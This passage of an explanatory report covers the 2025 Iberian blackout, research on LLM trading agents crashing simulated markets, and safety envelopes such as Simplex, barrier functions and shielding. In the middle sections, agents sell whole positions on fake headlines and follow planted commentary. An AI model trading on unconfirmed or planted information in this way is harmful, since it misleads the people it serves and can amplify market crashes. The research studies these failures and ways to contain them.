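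The argument was also about inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Solar power does not provide it in the same way. According to POWER, the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) distinguishes the overvoltage that started the failure from the frequency disturbances that later separated Spain from France. Inertia may matter in the second stage of other blackouts, even if it could not have stopped this one.

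Red Eléctrica blamed the generating companies, saying that conventional plants had not absorbed enough reactive power and that some plants had disconnected incorrectly. They in turn blamed Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association, Marina Serrano, said in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had operated the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation. This comes from large spinning generators, which can control voltage. She also accused Red Eléctrica of failing to correct a weakness that had already caused several alerts.

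EPRI's review supports part of her case. It found that the number of scheduled plants able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. Two large power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, so it is not a disinterested source, but others can check the number of plants online.

Both sides could be right, since running more plants and getting better performance from those already running would each have added absorption. They disagree most strongly about what the rules required. Red Eléctrica maintains that conventional plants had to regulate voltage dynamically, but the panel found that the rules did not specify dynamic behaviour. This finding weakens Red Eléctrica's position, because its planning may have relied on a fast response that even compliant plants were not clearly required to provide. However, some plants also failed to meet the weaker standard that the rules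 did set.

The panel did not assign legal liability. Experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led it, and its members included representatives of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, CNMC, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Having leaders from outside Spain and Portugal makes the panel's technical findings more credible than either side's own account, though it still depended on data from the companies involved.

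### Changes since the blackout

In June 2025, CNMC approved new rules that allow renewable plants to take part in active voltage control. The panel recommended a wider shift away from fixed power factors, a normal voltage range of 380 to 420 kV across Europe, checks on relay settings and real-time monitoring of reactive power. News reports count between 21 and 23 recommendations. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that the technology to implement them already exists and that the Spanish government has introduced several measures.

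In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator, CNMC, called on Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the plants that restart the grid after a blackout. It warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restart process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

In North America, a newer standard requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected for at least one second when the voltage is moderately above 110 percent of nominal. This gives other controls time to respond. But Albustami and colleagues point out that the standard applies to the voltage on the grid side of a plant's main transformer. A relay on the other side can still reach its limit while the grid voltage is in the range where the plant must stay connected.

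## Do learned models and LLM trading agents make cascades more likely?

Anyone who read Spain's 2014 decree could see that its fixed power factor did not vary with voltage. A learned model can't be checked this way because its assumptions aren't written down. They are somewhere in its internal numbers, of which there are often millions or billions. Developers choose the model's general form, and a training program then adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs match past data.

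A learned model's output also doesn't show when conditions fall outside those it was trained on. Suppose that selling q thousand shares lowers a price by q + 0.02·q² cents. A program trained on past orders of up to 10,000 shares estimates a fall of 1.15 cents per thousand shares. Within that range, its error never exceeds half a cent. For an order of 100,000 shares, it predicts a fall of 115 cents when the true fall is 300, and more data on small orders would not reveal the error.

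The limits are even harder to see in an LLM trading agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to read market information and decide trades. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a false news alert that had wiped $136 billion off share values within minutes in 2013. The model sold in 28 percent of trials, and most of its other replies identified the alert as a hoax. When the researchers replaced one person's name with his title, it sold in 96 percent of trials. Its replies to the original alert had apparently relied on recall of the event rather than an assessment of the claim. Tests on past crises can therefore make such a model look safer than it would be in a new crisis.

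Many traders may also use the same model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading designs, 12 of which reportedly used OpenAI's GPT-4 or a variant of it. Some of the released code now supports newer models, but a weakness in any widely used model could still cause a common-mode failure.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is prediction that alters the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose bad news would lower a share price by 2 percent on its own, and each percentage point of decline that a model forecasts causes sales that lower the price by another half point. A forecast of 2 percent then produces a fall of 3 percent. If developers retrain the model on that result and similar news arrives, the model forecasts 3 percent and the price falls by 3.5 percent. Repeated retraining moves both the forecast and the actual fall toward 4 percent, where they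 match.

The forecast causes half of that fall, yet the residual is zero, so a monitor that only compared predictions with outcomes would detect no error. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, call a related effect of retraining a "competence illusion". They credit Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with formalising performative prediction in machine learning.

Meng and Chen combine this feedback with similarity between AI systems. Their measure of the risk is

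r = φ·ρ·β/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how closely the AI systems' signals agree, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to the values being forecast, and λ′ is price impact. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The example above corresponds to an r of 0.5, which doubles the fall. The factor rises faster and faster, from 1.18 at r = 0.15 to 1.43 at 0.3 and 2.5 at 0.6.

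| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| r rises more than proportionally as AI use spreads | Derived within the model |
| A gradual rise in career pressure to adopt AI can cause a sudden jump in its use | Derived within the model |
| People lose skill by relying on AI, so reducing the pressure to its earlier level does not restore the earlier market | Derived within the model |
| φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28 | Estimated from data |
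| AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger | Calculated from the estimates |

Meng and Chen write that AI use reduces market depth, but in their equations it reduces price impact, λ, which their list of symbols defines as the inverse of depth. By that definition, the market gets deeper as AI use spreads, and r rises because the formula divides by λ. By contrast, a smaller price impact weakened the feedback in the earlier forced-sale calculations. The theorems may follow from the assumptions, but these inconsistencies make it doubtful that the formula describes crashes in general.

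The estimates are also uncertain. They come from quarterly reports of share holdings by 10,957 institutional managers between 2013 and 2024, which cannot show what happens in a crash lasting minutes. Meng and Chen infer the level of AI use from trends towards similar holdings, which could have other causes, such as index investing. They acknowledge that their estimate of β does not establish causation. The product of the three estimates is only about 0.12, so the result also depends heavily on the price impact.

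In one test, Meng and Chen compare this account with an explanation based on borrowing. If funds sell because they must repay debts at different speeds, their returns should diverge in a crisis. Among funds classed as AI users, the spread of returns was 8 percent higher in crises than in calm periods, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the other funds, it was 41 percent higher. This fits the idea that AI users make similar errors in all conditions, but Meng and Chen note that the data cover few crises.

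### What published trading agents lack

Wang and Saxena checked 15 trading agent designs for specific safeguards, but did not estimate market-wide risk. None of the designs describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. No design both records where news came from and requires a second source before acting on it. Seven of the designs have released code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The code released for one of them, QuantAgent, lacks the risk-monitoring agent and stop-loss that its paper describes.

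These are research designs, and none of the released code can send orders to a broker. A company that added this function could also add limits. US brokers must already have such limits under the market access rule, which Knight Capital broke. The review therefore shows what developers inherit if they copy the designs, not what trading firms run.

Slowness is another weakness. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, about as long as the E-mini market took to fall and begin to recover in 2010.

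### How three language models respond to a headline

Wang and Saxena tested how such agents would trade by giving three models 108 market snapshots each and asking for one order per snapshot. They repeated every case three times. The model held 300 shares and saw recent prices and its profit or loss. Half the snapshots also contained a false, unsourced report of bad news about the company.

| Model | After the fake headline | With no headline |
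|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sells in 77 percent of cases | Does not trade |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sells in every case | Sells in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall, if its position is already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sells in every case | Often buys after a fall if it has just bought the shares, but sometimes sells if its position is losing money |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They also sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. They differed more on other hoaxes. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two false news reports, usually on the grounds that the reports needed confirmation.

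### How 400 agents crash a simulated market

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share. Value traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes at staggered times, and traded as often as its model had in the snapshot test. They counted a price fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash.

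Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. It caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 400 agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents used.

A rough calculation helps explain the threshold. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar that the price is below $100. The price stops falling when they buy as fast as others sell, so steady selling of s shares per second should lower the price by about s/80 dollars. The headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents, so 400 DeepSeek agents sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes.

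| Sale | Shares per second | Estimated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selling program, 120,000 shares in 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large selling program, 220,000 shares in 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, 112,000 shares in 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The estimate works for the steady sales but is too low for the agents, probably because they sell their whole positions at once, so several large orders can arrive before the value traders have absorbed the earlier ones. The simulated market also becomes less liquid as prices swing.

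The results of splitting the orders support this explanation. When each agent divided its sale into four parts, 200 agents no longer caused any flash crashes after the headline, while 400 still caused one every time. If their orders arrived evenly, 200 agents would lower the price by about 2.9 percent and 400 by about 5.8 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold. Splitting orders can therefore prevent a crash only if the total sale is small enough for the market to absorb.

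The result that 400 agents always crash the market also depends on their orders arriving within the same four minutes. Real agents do not share a decision cycle. When each simulated agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of headline runs, while 600 agents caused one in 97 percent.

The simulated market is also small. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, roughly as in a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1 percent of them, but those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and act on one model's decisions.

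### A common-mode failure and a cascade

The headline crash is mainly a common-mode failure, in which the agents sell because they all read the same false report. Luna agents cause a crash even though they do not respond to price changes alone.

DeepSeek agents can also create a cascade without any attacker. In the simulation, a large selling program like the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. The initial fall put the agents' positions at a loss, which made them more likely to sell, and their sales lowered the price further. With the same number of Gemini agents, the price fell by only 10.8 percent, and Luna agents did not change the fall.

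This cascade was worse when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four. The fall reached 35.9 percent because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed their earlier sales. Reducing delay usually helps a controller that corrects deviations from its target, but these agents increased the deviation.

Mixing the three models limited the fall to 12.8 percent but did not prevent the headline crashes. Giving agents different investor roles, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader, can dilute a dangerous strategy or introduce one. When Wang and Saxena mixed roles among 200 DeepSeek agents, the market crashed after the headline in only 4 percent of runs. But the roles included a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall. With that role in the mix, 400 Luna agents deepened the 9.2 percent fall to 12.7 percent, although identical Luna agents had been harmless.

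### Safeguards in the simulation

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards outside the language model. An automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent of its full position. A source check blocked any response to news that a second source had not confirmed. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

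| Safeguard | Fake headline | Ordinary selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt and hard loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt and the loss limit together prevented the crashes caused by the headline and all the extra damage from agents that sold into falling prices. They did not prevent the original 9.2 percent fall, which the agents did not cause. The source check worked only against the headline, and if it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs.

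The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales triggered other agents' stop-losses, as happened with the relays in Spain.

The pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares did much less. It starts when a share's price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. It started in none of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average fell along with the price during the four minutes of selling. In runs with the large selling program, it started about twice per run and reduced the price drop with DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent.

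The automatic halt also has a drawback, which is that the agents' ordinary trading can trigger it. In an hour without any shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. But the price could still adjust to real bad news. When the share's real value fell by 8 percent, unrestricted agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value. With the halt and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

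The simulation probably makes halting look safer than it is. Its value traders keep buying however far the price falls, so the market still has buyers when the agents are halted. If agents were a large share of the buyers, halting them all could worsen a shortage of buyers, as firms' own trading pauses did in May 2010.

### Do language models trade alike?

The danger from many agents depends on how often they make the same mistake. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and separated each model's response to mispricing from the rest of its trading. The rest was more strongly correlated among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to this correlation.

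This limits what diversification can achieve. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining trades and ρ is their average correlation, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so adding more models could remove only about half of the variance. If the models were independent, using 100 of them would reduce the variance to about 0.0002.

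The link between capability and correlation is less certain than 21 data points would suggest, because they are all pairs drawn from the same seven models. Ross and colleagues also did not test whether this correlation causes crashes. Each of their simulated markets used copies of a single model, alongside traders who bought and sold at random.

In the simulations, pricing accuracy depended heavily on the information that agents shared. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the share's true value as language models replaced random traders. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether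 they followed instructions.

Other experiments find less agreement. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents built on GPT-4o-mini often made different trading decisions under identical market conditions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds substantial differences between model families. These results are compatible with Wang and Saxena's, because models that disagree about ordinary price movements may still all sell after an alarming headline. A low average correlation on normal days is therefore weak evidence about how the models would trade in a crisis.

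### The case for learned models

Language models may avoid some human errors. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) finds that they rely more than people do on an asset's underlying value and do not reproduce the large price bubbles seen in human experiments. But their strategies varied less than people's. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* finds that markets of LLM agents approached the expected equilibrium price less well than human markets did.

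Agents can also add liquidity by buying when others sell. Gemini agents bought after prices fell, but some began to sell as losses grew. With 800 Gemini agents, the ordinary selling program caused a flash crash in 92 percent of runs. This figure is unstable because it depends on a few sell decisions in the snapshot test. When Wang and Saxena resampled those decisions, the share of runs with a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

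Unlike a fixed formula, a learned model might adapt after a mistake. Seven of the 15 published designs describe some form of continued learning, but none has a recovery procedure that a crash would trigger. Retraining also happens after the event, and it can teach a model to predict the effects of its own trades without reducing those effects.

The evidence for benefits is therefore strongest in normal markets with reliable information. Meng and Chen also accept that AI can improve pricing and reduce costs when its use is moderate, systems differ and feedback is weak. Rare, larger crashes are still possible, because the same agents that improve prices on most days can all sell together on a bad day.

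### Official warnings

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) concludes that financial firms have not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks are likely to increase, possibly rapidly.

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in the same way to the same triggers. Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned in mid-2026 of a "market meltdown" caused by AI agents. If they mean this speech, they overstate it, because Breeden used the phrase only when asking whether markets might need new circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty models caused a meltdown.

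Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, who spoke at the same conference, worried in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that fast automated trading could spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective. Wang and Saxena's results give this concern some support, since fewer agents were needed to crash a thinner market.

In July 2026, Adrian wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He called for more data on which models firms use and how closely their trading is correlated. He also noted that well-governed AI could make decisions more diverse and improve liquidity in normal conditions.

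Central banks are still gathering evidence. In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market in which language models manage portfolios. Breeden said the work would help identify which features of an agent's design cause herding.

### Has it happened?

None of these studies or official statements documents a market-wide crash caused by LLM trading agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such crashes "mechanistically plausible". Meng and Chen suggest that the 12.4 percent fall in Japan's Nikkei index in August 2024 illustrates how similar algorithms can magnify a small shock. But the two studies they cite were published in 2014 and 2017, so neither can show what caused the 2024 fall.

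The lack of a documented case is only limited reassurance, because firms mostly keep autonomous AI away from trading decisions. A future case might also be hard to recognise because, as Adrian points out, opaque models make it harder for authorities to explain how trading systems behave under stress.

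## What is an interpretable safety envelope, and how does it work?

In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the automatic halt and the hard loss limit worked without any information about how the language models made decisions. Both enforced a safety envelope, or set of permitted states and actions. A safety filter is the component that enforces the envelope by changing or blocking proposed actions. Control engineers developed most of the theory for robots and aircraft whose main controller is too complex to prove safe in advance.

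### Safe states

Engineers write a limit as a function h of the system's state x, where a state is safe when h(x) is at least 0. If the voltage at a substation must stay within 10 kilovolts of its target, and x is its deviation from that target in kilovolts, then h(x) = 10 − |x|, which is the distance left before the limit. The safety filter leaves the controller's proposed action unchanged if it keeps h at or above 0, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does.

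Choosing h is hard because the safe set must leave out states that break no rule now but make a later violation unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time.

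Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it is safe if

h = 2d − v² ≥ 0

At 2 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 2 metres per second. The formula for this limit assumes that the brakes slow the car by 1 metre per second each second. If wet brakes slow it by only 0.8 metres per second each second, stopping from that speed takes 2.5 metres and the car hits the wall.

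### The voltage loop inside an envelope

The unstable voltage controller worked with b̂ = 2 when the true b was 5, so its swings kept growing. Suppose engineers add an envelope. They don't know b either, but they are confident that one unit of action never moves the voltage by more than 5 kilovolts. They require |x| to stay within 10 and cap the action at

|u| ≤ (10 − |x|)/5

No action can then move the voltage further than the distance left before the limit, whichever way it pushes.

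| Deviation | Proposed action | Largest permitted size | Action taken | Next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.6 | −1 | −3 |
| −3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| −2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −4 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

From there the cycle repeats. The envelope contains the error but does not correct it, so the voltage keeps swinging until somebody fixes b̂.

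This cap is stricter than safety requires, because it also restricts corrections towards the target. At a deviation of 6, any inward action of up to 3.2 would keep the deviation from falling below −10. A filter that made only the smallest necessary change would therefore allow the proposed −3. The deviation would go from 6 to −9, then keep swinging between 10 and −10, the limits of the permitted range. Minimal interference works well if the controller is usually right, but here the controller causes the swings. The stricter cap's flaw is that it permits no action at a deviation of exactly 10, even one that would bring the voltage back.

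The envelope also depends on a model. Suppose b is really 6, and a faulty controller pushes outward from a deviation of 6 with the permitted action of 0.8. The deviation then reaches 10.8, which exceeds the limit of 10. The original controller, which always pushes towards the target, would stay within 10 until b passed 9, but the engineers could not guarantee this for any other controller.

Still, the envelope's assumption is weaker than the controller's. The controller is stable only if b is positive and less than 4. The cap holds for any b between −5 and 5, so it works even if the controller pushes the system in the wrong direction. Engineers can also make the assumption more cautious without redesigning the controller. If they assumed b might be as high as 10, they would halve the cap and accept slower corrections.

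Two other assumptions are easier to overlook. The first is that the measurement is up to date. If the controller reads 0 when the deviation is 6, the cap permits an action of 2, and an outward push of that size takes the deviation to 16. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give each proposed action an expiry time and withhold it after that unless the system checks it again. The second assumption is that nobody else is acting. Five controllers that each obey the cap would together take the deviation from 6 to −14 in one step, so they would need to share a single allowance.

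### Simplex

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. It works in four steps:

1. The complex controller runs the system in normal conditions.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the current state.
3. Before the system leaves that recoverable region, the monitor switches to the simple controller.
4. Once the system is well inside the region again, the monitor returns control to the complex one.

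Ariane 5's second inertial unit failed because it ran the same program as the first. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), copying a component leaves a system open to correlated and design-level faults, so Simplex uses a different kind of controller as the backup.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. A small neural network, trained in simulation, balanced the rod, with a standard linear controller as backup. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm. An index of 0 meant perfect balance, and 1 marked the estimated edge of the region from which the backup could recover.

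When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance. The network took over again only after the backup had brought the index below 0.1, which is lower than the level that triggered the switch. This gap kept the two controllers from alternating rapidly, which can itself make a system unstable.

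The estimated region comes from a model of the pendulum. To test the estimate, Nesti and colleagues varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and sampled states along the region's edge. They found no states from which the backup would fail. This is somewhat reassuring, but the voltage controller's model was wrong by far more than 5 percent.

A guarantee requires the monitor to check the predicted next state as well as the current one, because one bad command can carry the system straight past the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues also left out this check because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments, but they advise other designers to allow for it.

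Predicting one step ahead may not be enough either. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a Simplex system for a mobile robot. Predicting one step ahead guaranteed safety in a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor. The researchers then used a more realistic simulator, which included effects those equations leave out, to find how far ahead the monitor needed to predict. Tests on the real robot gave a similar figure.

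Simplex has also worked on heavy machinery. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) reports 24 trials on a 6,000-kilogram robot, in which control returned from the recovery controller to the learned one eight times.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a broader term for any monitor and intervention that sit between a machine and its controller, which may be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe F3269, ASTM's first standard for using runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. The original version follows Simplex, and a later one allows other kinds of filter.

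The standard's design has several recovery functions. One might avoid the ground, another other aircraft, and a third forbidden airspace. Monitors check the aircraft against each boundary, and a decision module passes on either the main controller's command or a command from one of the recovery functions. Two recoveries can conflict, for instance if the only way to miss a hillside leads into forbidden airspace. Some designs deal with the most dangerous violation first, as a pilot would, and accept that the aircraft may cross the other boundary.

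An earlier system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), shows how this works in flight. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

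While the pilot flies, Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a terrain map plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system carries out the recovery until the aircraft will clear the ground. This avoids the difficult mathematics of calculating every safe state in advance, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to errors as the recovery path gets longer.

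The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on when they pulled up, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Acting earlier would have tolerated larger errors in the model, but pilots might then have switched the system off.

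### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the main controller alone until it takes over completely. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The condition is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is an increasing function that is 0 when h is 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. At every moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

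minimise (u − proposed action)², subject to the condition above

For the car approaching a wall, h = 2d − v². If u is its acceleration, then dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

Suppose the driver is 2 metres from the wall and demands full acceleration, u = 1.

| Speed (m/s) | h | Acceleration after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1 (unchanged) |
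| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

For controllers that act in steps, *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives a version with an allowance for model error:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

Here γ is the largest share of the remaining distance that the system may use up in one step, and c is a margin that must be at least as large as the effect of the model's error on h. From a deviation of 6, the voltage controller's model predicts that an action of −3 leads to 0, where h is 10. The true result is −9, where h is 1. The margin would have to be at least 9 to cover that error, which leaves little of the permitted range. A margin can therefore make up for a poor model, but only by forbidding many safe actions.

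*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a barrier whose model is wrong. The barrier was a learned function, trained on data with a friction coefficient of 1.0. The researchers then lowered the friction without retraining anything and compared a route planner with and without the filter on 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second.

| Friction | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
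|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter improved both safety and performance, and its advantage grew as the model became less accurate. With only 16 layouts, the safety difference at a friction of 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The single failure shows that the filter did not guarantee safety when its model was wrong.

A humanoid robot simulation in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gave a similar result. The filter kept a hand from hitting the torso despite a mismatch between the model and the robot. Without the filter, the hand passed more than 5 centimetres into the torso.

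### Shielding

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program may try dangerous actions along the way, and it may keep using them if they pay. A shield removes those actions from its choices. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Build a model that gives the probability of each result of each action.
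2. State what must not happen, such as a simulated agent slipping into lava.
3. Calculate the risk that each action in each state will lead to that event.
4. Block actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold.
5. Train the program on the actions that remain.

In its lava example, shielded agents broke the rule only a few times during training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava.

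The first step is the weak point, because engineers often have to estimate the probabilities from limited data. Suppose an action causes an accident 5 percent of the time. In 10 trials, there is a 60 percent chance of seeing no accident, and a shield that relies on the observed accident rate would treat the action as having no risk. A more cautious shield uses a confidence interval. After 10 trials without an accident, a standard 95 percent interval still includes risks of up to 31 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the shield would block the action until 368 trials had passed without an accident.

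*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game. The shields were given between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action. Shields that treated their estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety with a small or moderate number of samples, although they frequently earned high rewards. The cautious shields always met the requirement but earned less when data were scarce. In some cases, the researchers couldn't build a cautious shield because they had too little data to be confident enough that any way of acting was safe.

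Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the mathematical proof by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is better evidence for the cautious shields. The proof requires the true probabilities to lie within the estimated intervals. If the environment changes after the engineers collect their data, the guarantee no longer applies.

### What "interpretable" means

A safety envelope is interpretable if a person can read its limit, see why it acted and test it without understanding the model inside. For example, in the second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a neural network steered a small rover along a corridor while a separate program measured the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover approached an obstacle, the program limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

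Anyone can read those limits and, if the rover stops, see why from the measured distance. The researchers tested the frontal limits by driving the rover at a wall at about 3 metres per second, close to its top speed. This test required no knowledge of the neural network. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the envelope slowed the rover where necessary and it finished the course. These were demonstrations, not a large trial, but another laboratory could easily repeat them.

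The size of the side zones still depended on the network's behaviour. The researchers made these zones smaller than full safety required because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack broke that assumption, and the rover weaved closer to the walls, though it did not have to stop. Engineers have to find and remove such dependencies to keep an envelope separate from the model inside it.

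Interpretability is also a matter of degree. The pendulum's monitor uses a formula with ten distinct coefficients, compared with the network's 769 parameters. An engineer can check the formula by calculation, but most people would learn nothing from reading the coefficients. The rover's speed limits are much easier to understand.

A clear limit can still be the wrong one, as with the selling rule of May 2010 and the original MCAS limit on each activation. A useful limit has to apply to the quantity that causes the harm, such as contracts sold per minute or the total movement of the tail. If a limit applies to the wrong quantity, a reader who understands it at least has a chance of noticing.

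### Written limits and learned ones

| | Written limit | Learned barrier | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | People state a formula or number | A trained function takes the place of h | A trained program estimates whether a state or output is risky or unusual |
| How people check it | Read it and test it at its edge | Test it on many examples or try to verify the network | Measure its missed dangers and false alarms |
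| Main weakness | It may be too strict or omit a hazard | It may be wrong in conditions absent from its training data | It may miss a danger unlike those in its training data |

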